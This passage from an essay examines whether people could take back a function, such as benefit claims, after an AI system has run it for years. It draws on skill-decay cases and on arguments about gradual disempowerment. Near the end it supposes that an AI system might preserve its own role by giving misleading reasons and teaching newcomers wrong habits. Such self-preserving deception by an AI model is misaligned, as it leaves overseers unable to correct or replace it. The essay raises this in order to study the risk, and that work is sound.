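People could instead learn the practice that the AI system uses now, which already suits the volume and the connected systems. The Go players and mathematicians show that this can work. But the mathematicians had a written proof, and readers can check each step of a proof for themselves, so it doesn't matter whether the explanation describes how the machine found it.

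A decision on a person's benefit claim has no such proof. A model can fluently explain why it refused the claim, and the explanation can be reasonable without being the cause of the refusal. An official who learned from the explanation would learn a plausible practice that might give different results from the model's on the next case. The written record of a model's reasoning may also become less useful, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

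The help desk agents could learn without explanations because each suggestion was something a person could have thought of, such as a question to ask or a calmer way to begin. Learning from a model that weighs several hundred weak clues about every claim is different. An official could get a feel for its decisions by looking at thousands of them, but could not weigh several hundred clues in an afternoon, let alone do so consistently for every claimant.

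### Whether people need the same practice

One good reply to this is that people only need a practice that is good enough, not a reproduction of either one. The engineers who proposed a modern F-1 rocket engine never meant to copy the old one exactly, and several of the mathematicians reached the 9/4 result in their own ways. A new team could likewise invent its own way of deciding claims, and nobody would be worse off because it differed from the machine's.

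The reply is strongest where people can define "good enough" and check whether they have reached it. It also helps if people never had to match the machine. Go is thriving although every player would lose to a program, because players only have to beat one another. Some medical work may be similar. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so a hospital that withdrew the system from them would probably lose little.

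Losing an AI system's skill matters more where new decisions have to agree with earlier ones. Suppose an AI system has decided disability claims for twenty years and a human team takes over. Two people with the same condition, one assessed before the change and one after, may get different amounts, and each can fairly ask why. The new team could not explain the earlier decision, and might have trouble defending its own if the only precedents came from the AI system.

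People would also have to accept some losses with the new practice. A slower team needs longer deadlines, and a team that can handle a fifth of the cases needs fewer cases or simpler rules, like those the Dutch parliament adopted for student grants in 1986. Retrained officials could not make these changes alone, because legislators set the deadlines and rules, and other agencies or private companies may own the connected systems.

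## Keeping unused skills alive by exercise and periodic rebuilding

People would find it easier to take back a job they had never entirely stopped doing. A dormant capability is an ability that an organisation keeps for possible use but does not exercise in its ordinary work. Power companies, for example, have engineers who know how to restart a completely dead grid, though most never have to.

An organisation can preserve an unused skill by storing records, running drills, or doing the real job from time to time, whether or not it needs the result.

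| Method | Written knowledge | Individual skill | Team knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored records | Survives, gaps included | Fades, then goes when people leave | Goes when the team breaks up |
| Drills | Survives, and some gaps come to light | Survives for whatever the drill covers | Survives if the whole team takes part |
| Real production at intervals | Survives, and most gaps come to light | Survives if the interval is short enough | Survives, including dealings with suppliers |

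Records are cheap, but people discover what they leave out only when somebody tries to use them, as happened with Fogbank at Y-12. Drills reveal some of the gaps, but people practise only on problems that the drill's writer foresaw. Real production usually costs the most, but it also tests the materials and the budget, and it leaves a product to compare with the last one.

### A shrine rebuilt every twenty years

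The Ise Shrine in central Japan, Shinto's most revered site, is the best-known case of making the real thing at regular intervals to keep skills alive. According to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*, builders first renewed the shrine in 690, and a legal code of the early tenth century required officials to rebuild it every twenty years with entirely new materials. Each cycle now covers more than sixty structures and 1,576 treasures and vestments, including weapons and weaving tools. The 63rd rebuilding began publicly in 2025 and will end in 2033. The Associated Press (2025) puts its cost at $390 million, or about $20 million a year over the twenty-year cycle.

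The halls at Ise have thatched roofs and bare cypress posts set directly into the ground, so they rot. In 1906 two men suggested to Emperor Meiji that posts on stone bases, with concrete under the floor, would last fifty or sixty years and give the forests time to recover. He refused, on the grounds that the shrine should keep the ancient way of building. Okada, Katsuyama and colleagues (2013) tell this story in the symposium *伊勢の式年遷宮を考える* ("Thinking about the Periodic Rebuilding of Ise"). If he had agreed, the rebuildings would have been so far apart that few craftsmen would have worked on more than one.

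With a twenty-year interval, a carpenter can work on one rebuilding as a junior at 25, on the next as a senior at 45, and on the one after as an adviser at 65. If craftsmen work from 20 to 65, their ages are evenly spread, and nobody leaves early, 56 per cent of those at each rebuilding would have worked on the one before. The share would be 33 per cent with a thirty-year interval and 11 per cent with a forty-year interval. Beyond 45 years, nobody would have worked on the previous rebuilding, and everyone would be working from records.

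Actual careers are less orderly. Kawai Takami, whom Kyoto Journal interviewed, was thatching traditional houses when he mentioned the coming rebuilding to a colleague who was already working on it. He sent in a CV, passed the tests, and spent three and a half years on the 62nd rebuilding. He planned to return for the next one and take down his own work.

Kawai also used his skill on other buildings, and Japan has other temples and shrines that keep carpenters busy. According to a profile published by the Government of Japan (2018), a temple carpenter named Ogawa spent 27 years with a master whose only direct lesson was a wood shaving so thin that it was almost transparent. Much of the skill Ise needs therefore survives because people practise it elsewhere between rebuildings.

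The makers of the treasures have less other work, since hardly anyone else orders such things. An order every twenty years may teach the craft, but it does not provide a living. In ancient times workshops in the capital made the treasures in about three months, but today they take eight years or more. Okada and colleagues infer that the skills were once common and have become rare, and compare the remaining makers to an endangered species. In *討論* ("Discussion"), the record of the debate that followed, one speaker recalls that the makers of a type of woven box disappeared almost immediately after the Second World War.

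### The gap of more than a century

Ise has two main shrines, the Inner and the Outer. In the Middle Ages a rice tax on estates across Japan paid for rebuilding them, but landowners kept asking for exemptions, and the tax ended in 1431. Builders renewed the Outer Shrine for the last time in 1434 and the Inner in 1462. War reached Kyoto in 1467, and the carpenters and craftsmen on whom the rebuilding depended left the city.

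Rebuilding resumed at the Outer Shrine in 1563, after a Buddhist nun named Seijun raised money from warlords. Both shrines were rebuilt in 1585. The Inner Shrine had gone 123 years without a full rebuilding and the Outer 129, so nobody alive had worked on the earlier ones. But some practice had continued. Horikawa's study of temporary transfers, *仮殿遷宮の研究* (2021), describes how priests kept moving the deities to temporary halls during the gap. By 1585, the builders of the Inner Shrine could also learn from people who had worked on the Outer one 22 years before.

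The priests and carpenters who rebuilt Ise Shrine in 1585 recovered the ceremonies, the twenty-year cycle and a building of the same general type. Scholars dispute whether it was the same building. In *The Roots of Ise Shrine and the Folk Architecture of Sulawesi*, Inoue argues that the rebuilders had "no exact memory of the shrines" and worked without precision, and that craftsmen refined the design again after 1868. He advises archaeologists not to use the present halls as a model for prehistoric ones. Few people in 1585 could have checked the new halls against the old ones, which had fallen into ruin.

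The treasures are easier to check because some old ones survive. For centuries officials from the capital came to draw the sets that were twenty and forty years old, and inspectors rejected new pieces that were wrong in number, colour or material. Yet the shrine's swords, originally straight, had become curved by about the fifteenth century. Okada and colleagues point out that the curved swords date from a period when the system was in decline, so it may have worked better earlier.

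Copying from recent copies makes this kind of drift likely, because each copy's errors become part of the standard for the next, and priests used to burn or bury the older sets. If each copy could differ from the last by an unnoticed 1 per cent, then after sixty copies an object could be about 8 per cent off if the errors went in random directions, or about 80 per cent off if they all went the same way. In 1920 an official committee used surviving old objects and texts to restore earlier forms. Continuous practice had preserved the ability to make the treasures, but people needed records and old specimens to know what the treasures should look like.

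Methods changed too. In 1268 workers felled timber for the Outer Shrine, floated it downriver and prepared to raise the roof ridge within about two weeks. Builders today season the wood for years and cut slits in the posts to control cracking. They also use planes and saws that did not exist in 1268.

Builders can now compare the shrine's old and new halls side by side for only a few months every twenty years. Nikkenren (2013), Japan's federation of construction companies, sent 38 people to see them in October 2013. For much of the period after 1585, the shrine seems to have left each old hall standing until it needed the site again, which gave craftsmen far longer to study it.

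Rebuilding the shrine on schedule did not preserve all knowledge of its customs. In 1871, two years after a rebuilding, the government dismissed nearly all the hereditary priests and appointed new ones. When the prince who headed the shrine asked the new priests about its customs, they said they knew nothing about the time before their appointment. The shrine founded a college in 1882 to study its traditions.

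### Staying ready for a nuclear test

The United States keeps its ability to carry out a nuclear test mostly through records, equipment and related work. In 2017 the National Nuclear Security Administration estimated that it would need 6 to 10 months to prepare a simple explosion, 24 to 36 months for one with full instruments, and about five years for a test of a new design. Nobody has checked these estimates by preparing a test. Crews in Nevada use some of the same skills in small plutonium experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

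In the mid-2000s Congress spent roughly $20 million a year on test readiness, aiming to cut the time needed to prepare a test to 18 months. Funding then fell, and by about 2010 the programme no longer had its own budget line.

President Trump's call at the end of October 2025 to resume testing might have shown whether the estimates were right. But he addressed it to the Department of War, and as Lewis and Stein observed, the Department of Energy does the testing. Within days the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, reported a further objection, that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would test as well and gain knowledge they lack.

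No nuclear explosion had followed by early December 2026. The September experiment in Nevada, described earlier, imitated a "decoupled" nuclear test, one that a country muffles to avoid detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that China is alleged to be carrying out such tests in secret. Experiments like the one in Nevada give tunnel and instrument crews some practice but weapons designers hardly any. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

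In 2015 Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which gives laboratory staff practice in conceiving, designing and building prototypes that need not enter the stockpile. One of its legal purposes is to transfer knowledge and direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. By 2020 it cost about $70 million a year. Newcomers can take a design from idea to hardware, which they rarely get to do when maintaining old weapons. The exercises do not test the designers' computer codes, though, because the prototypes are not exploded.

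### Stars, hand flying and dead grids

The United States Naval Academy cut its full course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, and the Navy had stopped teaching the subject altogether by about 2006. Satellite positioning was far more accurate and much easier, but it left ships without an independent backup if an enemy jammed it. The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in the method in 2011, and the Academy resumed brief lessons in 2015. The gap was short, and the academy that trains merchant officers had never stopped teaching the method, so the Navy could learn it again from people who used it.

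The Academy's lessons took about three hours, which is enough to learn how the method works but probably not to get a reliable position from a moving deck at dusk. Practising with satellite positioning switched on is ideal for learning, because navigators can check their answers at once. Someone who has to rely on the skill will have no such check, and may be under attack.

Airline pilots are in a similar position. The simulator study described earlier found that their weak point was the thinking behind manual flying. In January 2013 the American aviation regulator, the FAA, urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload was low. Its European counterpart also encouraged more manual flying that year. Practising at quiet times is sensible with passengers on board, but pilots most need the skill when the automation fails and the workload is high.

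The advice was also voluntary. In 2016 a government audit found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. American airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, but the rule sets no minimum time for flying by hand.

Simulators can reproduce dangerous conditions, but usually not surprise. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 airline pilots through emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well and similarly when emergencies were presented as they had been in training. When the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly, their responses varied widely and some were poor, so part of what they had learned was to recognise the drill.

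Restarting a dead grid requires generators that can start without outside power. Engineers use them to energise small areas, gradually add other power stations and customers to each, and then join the areas together. North American rules require a test of each such generator at least every three years, yearly training for control-room staff, and two restoration drills a year in each region. In PJM, the grid region around Pennsylvania, customers paid about $70 million a year for these generators through their bills in the early 2020s, or roughly a dollar for each person served.

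The tests cover the machines one at a time, and simulations cover the coordination. Neither did much to prepare Texas for February 2021, when extreme cold brought the state's grid within minutes of total collapse. More than half of the 28 generators meant to restart the grid broke down, lost output or failed to start at some point during the storm. The generators had been available on ordinary days, but the cold that threatened the grid also disabled them.

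When a real blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators restored power to nearly everyone by the next morning. They had help from the working grids of France and Morocco, but a country whose neighbours had also lost power would not have that help.

Drills tend to leave out the conditions that matter. In each of these cases, the skill becomes necessary because something else has gone wrong, and that failure also makes the skill harder to use. An office that practised deciding claims by hand while its AI system was running would have a similar problem. Staff could use the usual databases and would have a normal number of cases. In a real takeover, the databases might be down, the backlog might be growing, and the public might already distrust the office.

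### An illustration: 2 per cent of a million cases

Real cases avoid some of the weaknesses of drills, so an organisation might set aside a share of its ordinary work for people. As an invented example, suppose an AI system decides a million benefit claims a year, an officer needs 200 real cases a year to stay competent, and the government wants 100 competent officers in reserve. The officers would then need 20,000 cases a year, or 2 per cent of the total.

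If each case takes three hours, an officer spends 600 hours a year on them, about a third of a working year. The whole reserve spends 60,000 hours a year, or about 35 full-time staff. At $100,000 each, including overheads, that costs $3.5 million a year, or $3.50 for each of the million claims. The officers can spend the rest of their time on other work, such as checking the system's decisions.

A reserve of a hundred officers, kept together as a team, would mainly teach, because it would be too small to run the function itself. At three hours a case, a million claims would need about 1,800 people.

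The 2 per cent figure assumes that each officer needs 200 cases a year to stay skilled, and nobody has measured that number for benefit officers. An office could estimate it by giving some officers 100 cases a year and others 300, then testing everyone on the same difficult files. If officers turned out to need 500, the government would have to reserve 5 per cent of claims or settle for 40 officers.

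Choosing the cases is harder than counting them. If the office picks 2 per cent at random and one claim in fifty is difficult, each officer will see about four difficult claims a year. An officer will see a problem that occurs in one claim in 5,000 only about once in 25 years, though the reserve as a whole will see about four a year. Officers would therefore need to discuss unusual cases with each other, as hospital doctors do.

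If the office instead sent people only the cases that the AI system rated as difficult, they might not see the ones it got wrong with high confidence. Michigan's software would have treated Martin's mismatched earnings as a simple case of fraud, so this rule would have kept the claim away from the people most likely to understand it. Officers who saw only difficult claims might also forget what an ordinary one looks like.

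A mixture would work better. Each officer could take 100 random cases and 100 that people had chosen for difficulty or variety. If officers decided the random cases before seeing the system's answer, the office would also have 10,000 independent comparisons a year, enough to measure the disagreement rate between officers and the system to within about a percentage point.

Claimants in the 2 per cent would wait longer for a decision, and some would get a worse one if the system were more accurate than the officers. The office could compare the officer's answer with the system's and have a second officer settle any difference before sending the decision out. But knowing that somebody would catch their mistakes might make officers less careful, and the exercise would become more like a drill.

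### Who pays, and why reserves disappear

An office pays for a reserve every year but benefits from it once, if ever, and probably under a different manager. A manager who cuts it saves money immediately and sees no harm, because the AI system goes on deciding claims as before. If the system has worked for ten years, the reserve can look unnecessary. In the illustration, the officers would also be the slowest and most expensive part of the operation on any ordinary measure.

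Medieval landowners who sought exemption from the tax that funded the rebuilding of the Ise shrine behaved much like this. Each exemption saved a landowner rice, and none stopped the rebuilding by itself, but eventually there was no tax left. After 1585 the shrine relied on fewer and larger payers, first the ruling warlords and then the state, and the rebuilding became regular again. Since 1945 it has depended on private support.

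Grid restart has probably lasted because regulators require it and customers pay a small charge that most never notice. The advice on hand flying had neither form of support, and test readiness depended on Congress voting money each year. A government could protect a reserve of benefit officers in the same way, by writing the obligation into law and adding a few dollars to the price of each automated decision. A legal minimum of 20,000 cases would be harder to cut than a budget, but a ministry short of money could still meet it by sending the officers its 20,000 easiest claims.

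## Whether people could take back a function that AI runs

An office that had let its reserve of practised officers disappear would have to rely on whoever was supervising the AI system. Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and automation removes the daily practice that would prepare people for it.

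An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After years of only watching, the experienced operator becomes inexperienced again. He may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own clumsy correction. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

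When Bainbridge wrote in 1983, many supervisors of automated plants had once done the job by hand. She reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. MacKenzie and Spinardi made much the same point about weapons designers in 1995.

### The weapons argument applied to an office

Applied to an office, the uninvention argument has these premises:

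1. Doing the work well takes judgement that nobody has fully written down.
2. People acquire this judgement by working alongside someone who has it, or by long trial and error.
3. Once an AI system does the work, staff stop practising and newcomers never start.
4. The surviving manuals and case files, and the AI system itself, do not give newcomers enough to copy from.

If all this is true, people who wanted the function back after a generation would have to reinvent it.

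The claim about unwritten judgement is weaker here than for weapons, at least for rule-bound work such as speeding fines, though it is probably as strong for child protection. Learning is also easier in an office, where staff have plenty of cases to practise on and can often get help from another state.

The claim about lost practice may be stronger. Congress kept paying for weapons designers after 1992 because it wanted to keep their skill, whereas an office often buys an AI system so that it can stop paying for skill. For most offices, though, this loss is only predicted so far. Most of the systems in Canada's public register, for example, are tools for officials who still make the final decisions. Computers run some functions almost alone, but the clearest examples, such as Dutch student grants, are old systems that follow fixed rules.

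Whether officials stay in practice depends on how many cases they still decide without help, and a register of AI systems is a poor guide to that number. A caseworker who approves fifty AI-drafted decisions a day has the authority to decide but may get hardly any practice.

It is harder to judge whether newcomers would have enough to copy from. An AI system might be able to teach them and, unlike the experts at weapons laboratories, it would not retire. But the work may have changed so much to fit the system that the old files no longer describe it.

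An office would also have less time to relearn its work. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could spend five years rebuilding them without interrupting daily life, but benefit claims arrive every day. Officials would have to relearn the work while doing it, or keep the AI system running while they learned, which would not help if the system had failed or they no longer trusted it.

### Losing the computers overnight

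On 19 March 2019 attackers locked the files of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay and shut down its network. The whole workforce used pen and paper for the first few days, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), an article published by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery.

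Extruded Solutions, the division that makes aluminium components, suffered most. It was running at half its capacity that Friday, according to Adomaitis (2019). On 5 April, Claims Journal (2019) reported that three of its units were producing about 90 per cent of normal output and a fourth about 75 per cent. Five weeks after the attack, the division was still at about 85 per cent (Process Engineering, *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack*, 2019). The company's other divisions produced close to their normal output, but with much more labour. The company's documented losses came to more than 800 million kroner, or roughly $70 million to $90 million.

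Most of the difficulty came from missing information. Many factories could still run, but their staff did not know what customers had ordered and searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium was almost unaffected because its sales manager, who distrusted the computers, printed all the orders every Monday.

In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Hydro's head of communications, Halvor Molland, says the company had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back and offered to help. Molland thought newspapers went too far in saying that pensioners had saved Hydro, but the company concluded that it should put some manual controls back. If Hydro had automated the machines forty years earlier, there might have been no retirees who had run them by hand.

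Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, switched off all its computer systems after a cyber attack in May 2021, during the pandemic. Recovery took more than four months. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the service commissioned, staff had restored about half of the applications after a month and 1,075 of 1,087 by 21 September.

For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues interviewed 36 staff in groups that autumn. Many staff had never kept records on paper, and more experienced colleagues had to train them. Services that still used paper hardly noticed the attack. Elsewhere, staff kept care going but said the strain was worse than during the pandemic. One, who had helped reconstruct high-dose cancer treatments from memory, still woke at four in the morning thinking about it. The participants volunteered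 and described their own efforts, so the study is better evidence of how they coped than of what they got wrong.

Experience was little help in radiotherapy, because staff had no manual method to go back to. A computer has to send each patient's treatment plan to the radiation machine, so all five public centres stopped, interrupting the treatment of 513 people. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) describes how the centres could not look up who their patients were, so they appealed through the national media for patients to phone in and searched confidential waste bins for notes. All five were treating people again within 11 working days, though in early June they were still at half capacity. Private hospitals, which the attack had not affected, treated the emergencies. Chemotherapy continued with little disruption because hospitals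 had not yet adopted electronic prescribing nationally.

Both organisations had a great advantage over an office trying to take back a function that AI runs. Irish doctors had been diagnosing and treating patients until the day before the attack, so they lost their tools and records but kept their judgement. An office that had left its decisions to an AI system for twenty years would be missing all three. The weeks and months these recoveries took are therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of how long such an office would need. The skills that had lapsed, running machines by hand and keeping paper charts, came back quickly because older people remembered them. They were also much simpler than judging whether a claimant meant to deceive.

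### Taking work back from contractors

Governments have more experience of planned returns, because they often outsource services and later bring them back in-house. In *Insourcing and outsourcing*, Warner and Hefetz used survey data on 67 American local government services and found that between 2002 and 2007, governments took services back about as often as they newly outsourced them. In June 2026 Britain's government told large departments to write five-year plans for rebuilding in-house capabilities that outsourcing had eroded (*Ambition to end era of ‘outsourcing by default’*).

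*Government outsourcing* (Sasse, Nickson and colleagues, 2020), a report from the British think tank the Institute for Government, draws on interviews with officials and suppliers about taking outsourced services back. Many councils had outsourced waste collection in the 1980s or 1990s and had few employees left who had ever run it. They had to find out who used the service, when demand rose, who the suppliers were and what hours the staff worked. One council learned only after taking back its cleaning that the cleaners had been pushing a broken vacuum cleaner around for two hours every morning. The contract required them to vacuum but did not require anyone to repair the equipment.

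Councils mostly got the missing knowledge by hiring people who had it. One that successfully took back waste collection relied heavily on a new manager who had spent years running similar services for private contractors. Another could not find anyone suitable to run housing repairs and had to appoint a temporary manager for six months. Sasse and colleagues recommend starting to plan at least two years ahead, which seems short for work that a council has not done since the 1980s.

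A council that outsourced its bin collection can take it back because people went on collecting bins throughout, but for a different employer. An AI supplier employs engineers, so a government that ended its contract would find few caseworkers there to hire. The published cases also overrepresent successes, because an official who doubts that a council could run a service again can simply renew the contract. Even so, they show that a public body can lose nearly all its own memory of a service and still get the service back, if it can recruit people who still have the skill.

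### Whether people could still insist

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that people could take much back. They argue that governments serve citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. Officials can also bend harsh rules, and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI systems take over these roles, a government needs its citizens' cooperation less and has less reason to consider their interests, much as some governments funded by oil revenue are less responsive to taxpayers.

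Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible even if AI never suddenly seizes power. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby against restrictions, and countries that hold back may fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in a skill once they think machines will take it over, even before the machines can do the work. If so, an office might already be short of trained newcomers when it switches to AI.

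Their argument is mainly about power, and a government with plenty of capable officials could still find it politically impossible to take a function back from AI. But power depends partly on skill. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. The operators could do this because they knew how to run the process by hand, and successors who had only ever watched the screens would not have risked it.

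Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so the decline may take a different course or reverse. The history of British outsourcing supports him, since governments of both main parties extended it for decades and ministers are now trying to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They reply that pressure in one area spills into the others, so a public that tries to use the state to protect jobs, for example, will face companies with growing influence over the state.

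Both papers rely on arguments from history and incentives, and neither measures how dependent any government has become on AI. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect that people will sometimes want a function back, but resistance alone does not enable anyone to run it. If a public backlash came five years after an office automated claims processing, the office could rehire many of its old caseworkers, but after thirty years it might find only a few, all retired.

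### Replacing one AI system with another

An office that was unhappy with one AI system could buy another instead of giving the work back to people. Switching is a good response to most ordinary problems, such as high prices, unreliable service or a bankrupt supplier. It helps much less if officials distrust AI systems in general, or suspect a flaw that several of them share. Shared flaws are plausible when developers train their systems on similar data by similar methods.

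Comparing two systems can make a shared flaw harder to notice. Suppose both give a yes-or-no decision on the same million claims, and each is wrong on 5 per cent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 95,000 claims and agree on a wrong answer in 2,500. If they share half of their mistakes, they will disagree on 50,000 claims and agree on a wrong answer in 25,000. An office that judged the systems by how often they agreed would be more confident in the second case, even though the comparison would miss ten times as many errors.

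Settling the 95,000 disagreements, at three hours a claim, would also occupy about 165 full-time officials, all of whom would need the judgement that the office had stopped maintaining. A third AI system could be used to settle them, but it might share the flaw too. Bainbridge described a related task as impossible in 1983. If a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the person checking the computer has no sound basis for overruling it.

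### Part-time practice and old files

Others would reply that AI systems seldom take over a whole job, and that the people who do the rest stay in practice. Judging by the Canadian register, this seems true of many offices now. But whether people stay in practice depends on which part of the job they keep. Bainbridge pointed out that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, because people no longer build up their knowledge on routine work. Watching the system doesn't replace that work, and even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

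Frequent failures keep people practised. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience controlling the process, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. An office whose AI system fails every week could be better prepared to take over the work than one whose system last failed ten years ago. Partial automation therefore protects people's skills less as AI systems improve, unless the office sets aside ordinary cases for people to handle. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift.

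Officials could probably also relearn rule-bound functions from records. For other functions, records may not be enough. Bainbridge thought it was not enough to give people procedures for unfamiliar events, because no set of procedures covers everything and the reader has to fill in the gaps.

After an AI system had run an office for twenty years, nearly all the recent cases in the archive would be the system's own decisions. Newcomers who studied them would learn to imitate the system they were replacing, including any unfair treatment of a group of claimants that had led the office to take the work back. They would need the older files, from when people decided the claims, and a reliable record of which files those were. The office could easily make that record on the day it automated, but might find it impossible to reconstruct later.

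### If the old system does not help

An AI system that had run a function for years would be the obvious source of help in taking it back, since it could summarise cases, explain the current rules and set exercises for new staff. Councils are similarly tempted to rely on outgoing contractors, who know the service best but often have little incentive to cooperate once they have lost the work. Sasse and colleagues advise councils to use contractors' knowledge anyway, and think most should cooperate to protect their reputation and win other contracts. A company that supplies AI to many governments would have a similar incentive, though it might still refuse to hand over a model or case data that it owned.

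However, a reputation does not make the AI system itself cooperate. Training might leave a system with a tendency to preserve its own role, though this danger is hypothetical for a benefits office. Such a system could give misleading reasons for old decisions or teach newcomers slightly wrong habits. If it also marked their exercises, they would appear to be progressing well. Buying a second system to check the first would help only if officials had reason to trust the second.

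The ransomware attacks show what happens when attackers control the information an organisation needs. Hydro could refuse to pay because it had backups separate from its main network. Its security chief, Torstein Gimnes Are, said paying would not have solved the problem anyway, since the company would still have had to rebuild its systems to be sure the attackers were gone. The Irish service was less prepared because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. It recovered as fast as it did partly because the attackers released the key to the locked files after six days. PwC thought it highly likely that some data would have been lost without the key.

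An office could protect itself in the same way, by keeping readable copies of its case records where the AI system cannot alter them. It could also ask officials from another state where people still decide claims to mark newcomers' work. If the system still functions, the office can take the work back gradually, as one British council did when it brought planned housing upgrades in-house and left emergency repairs with the contractor for the time being. The office could not do this if it suddenly lost trust in the system, because it would want to switch the system off at once.

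The worst case would be losing trust in every AI system after a generation in which no state had kept human caseworkers. Governments paid benefits before they had computers, so people could certainly do it again. They would probably have to start with much simpler rules, such as a flat payment that ignored irregular earnings, and some claimants would get less than they did under the old ones.
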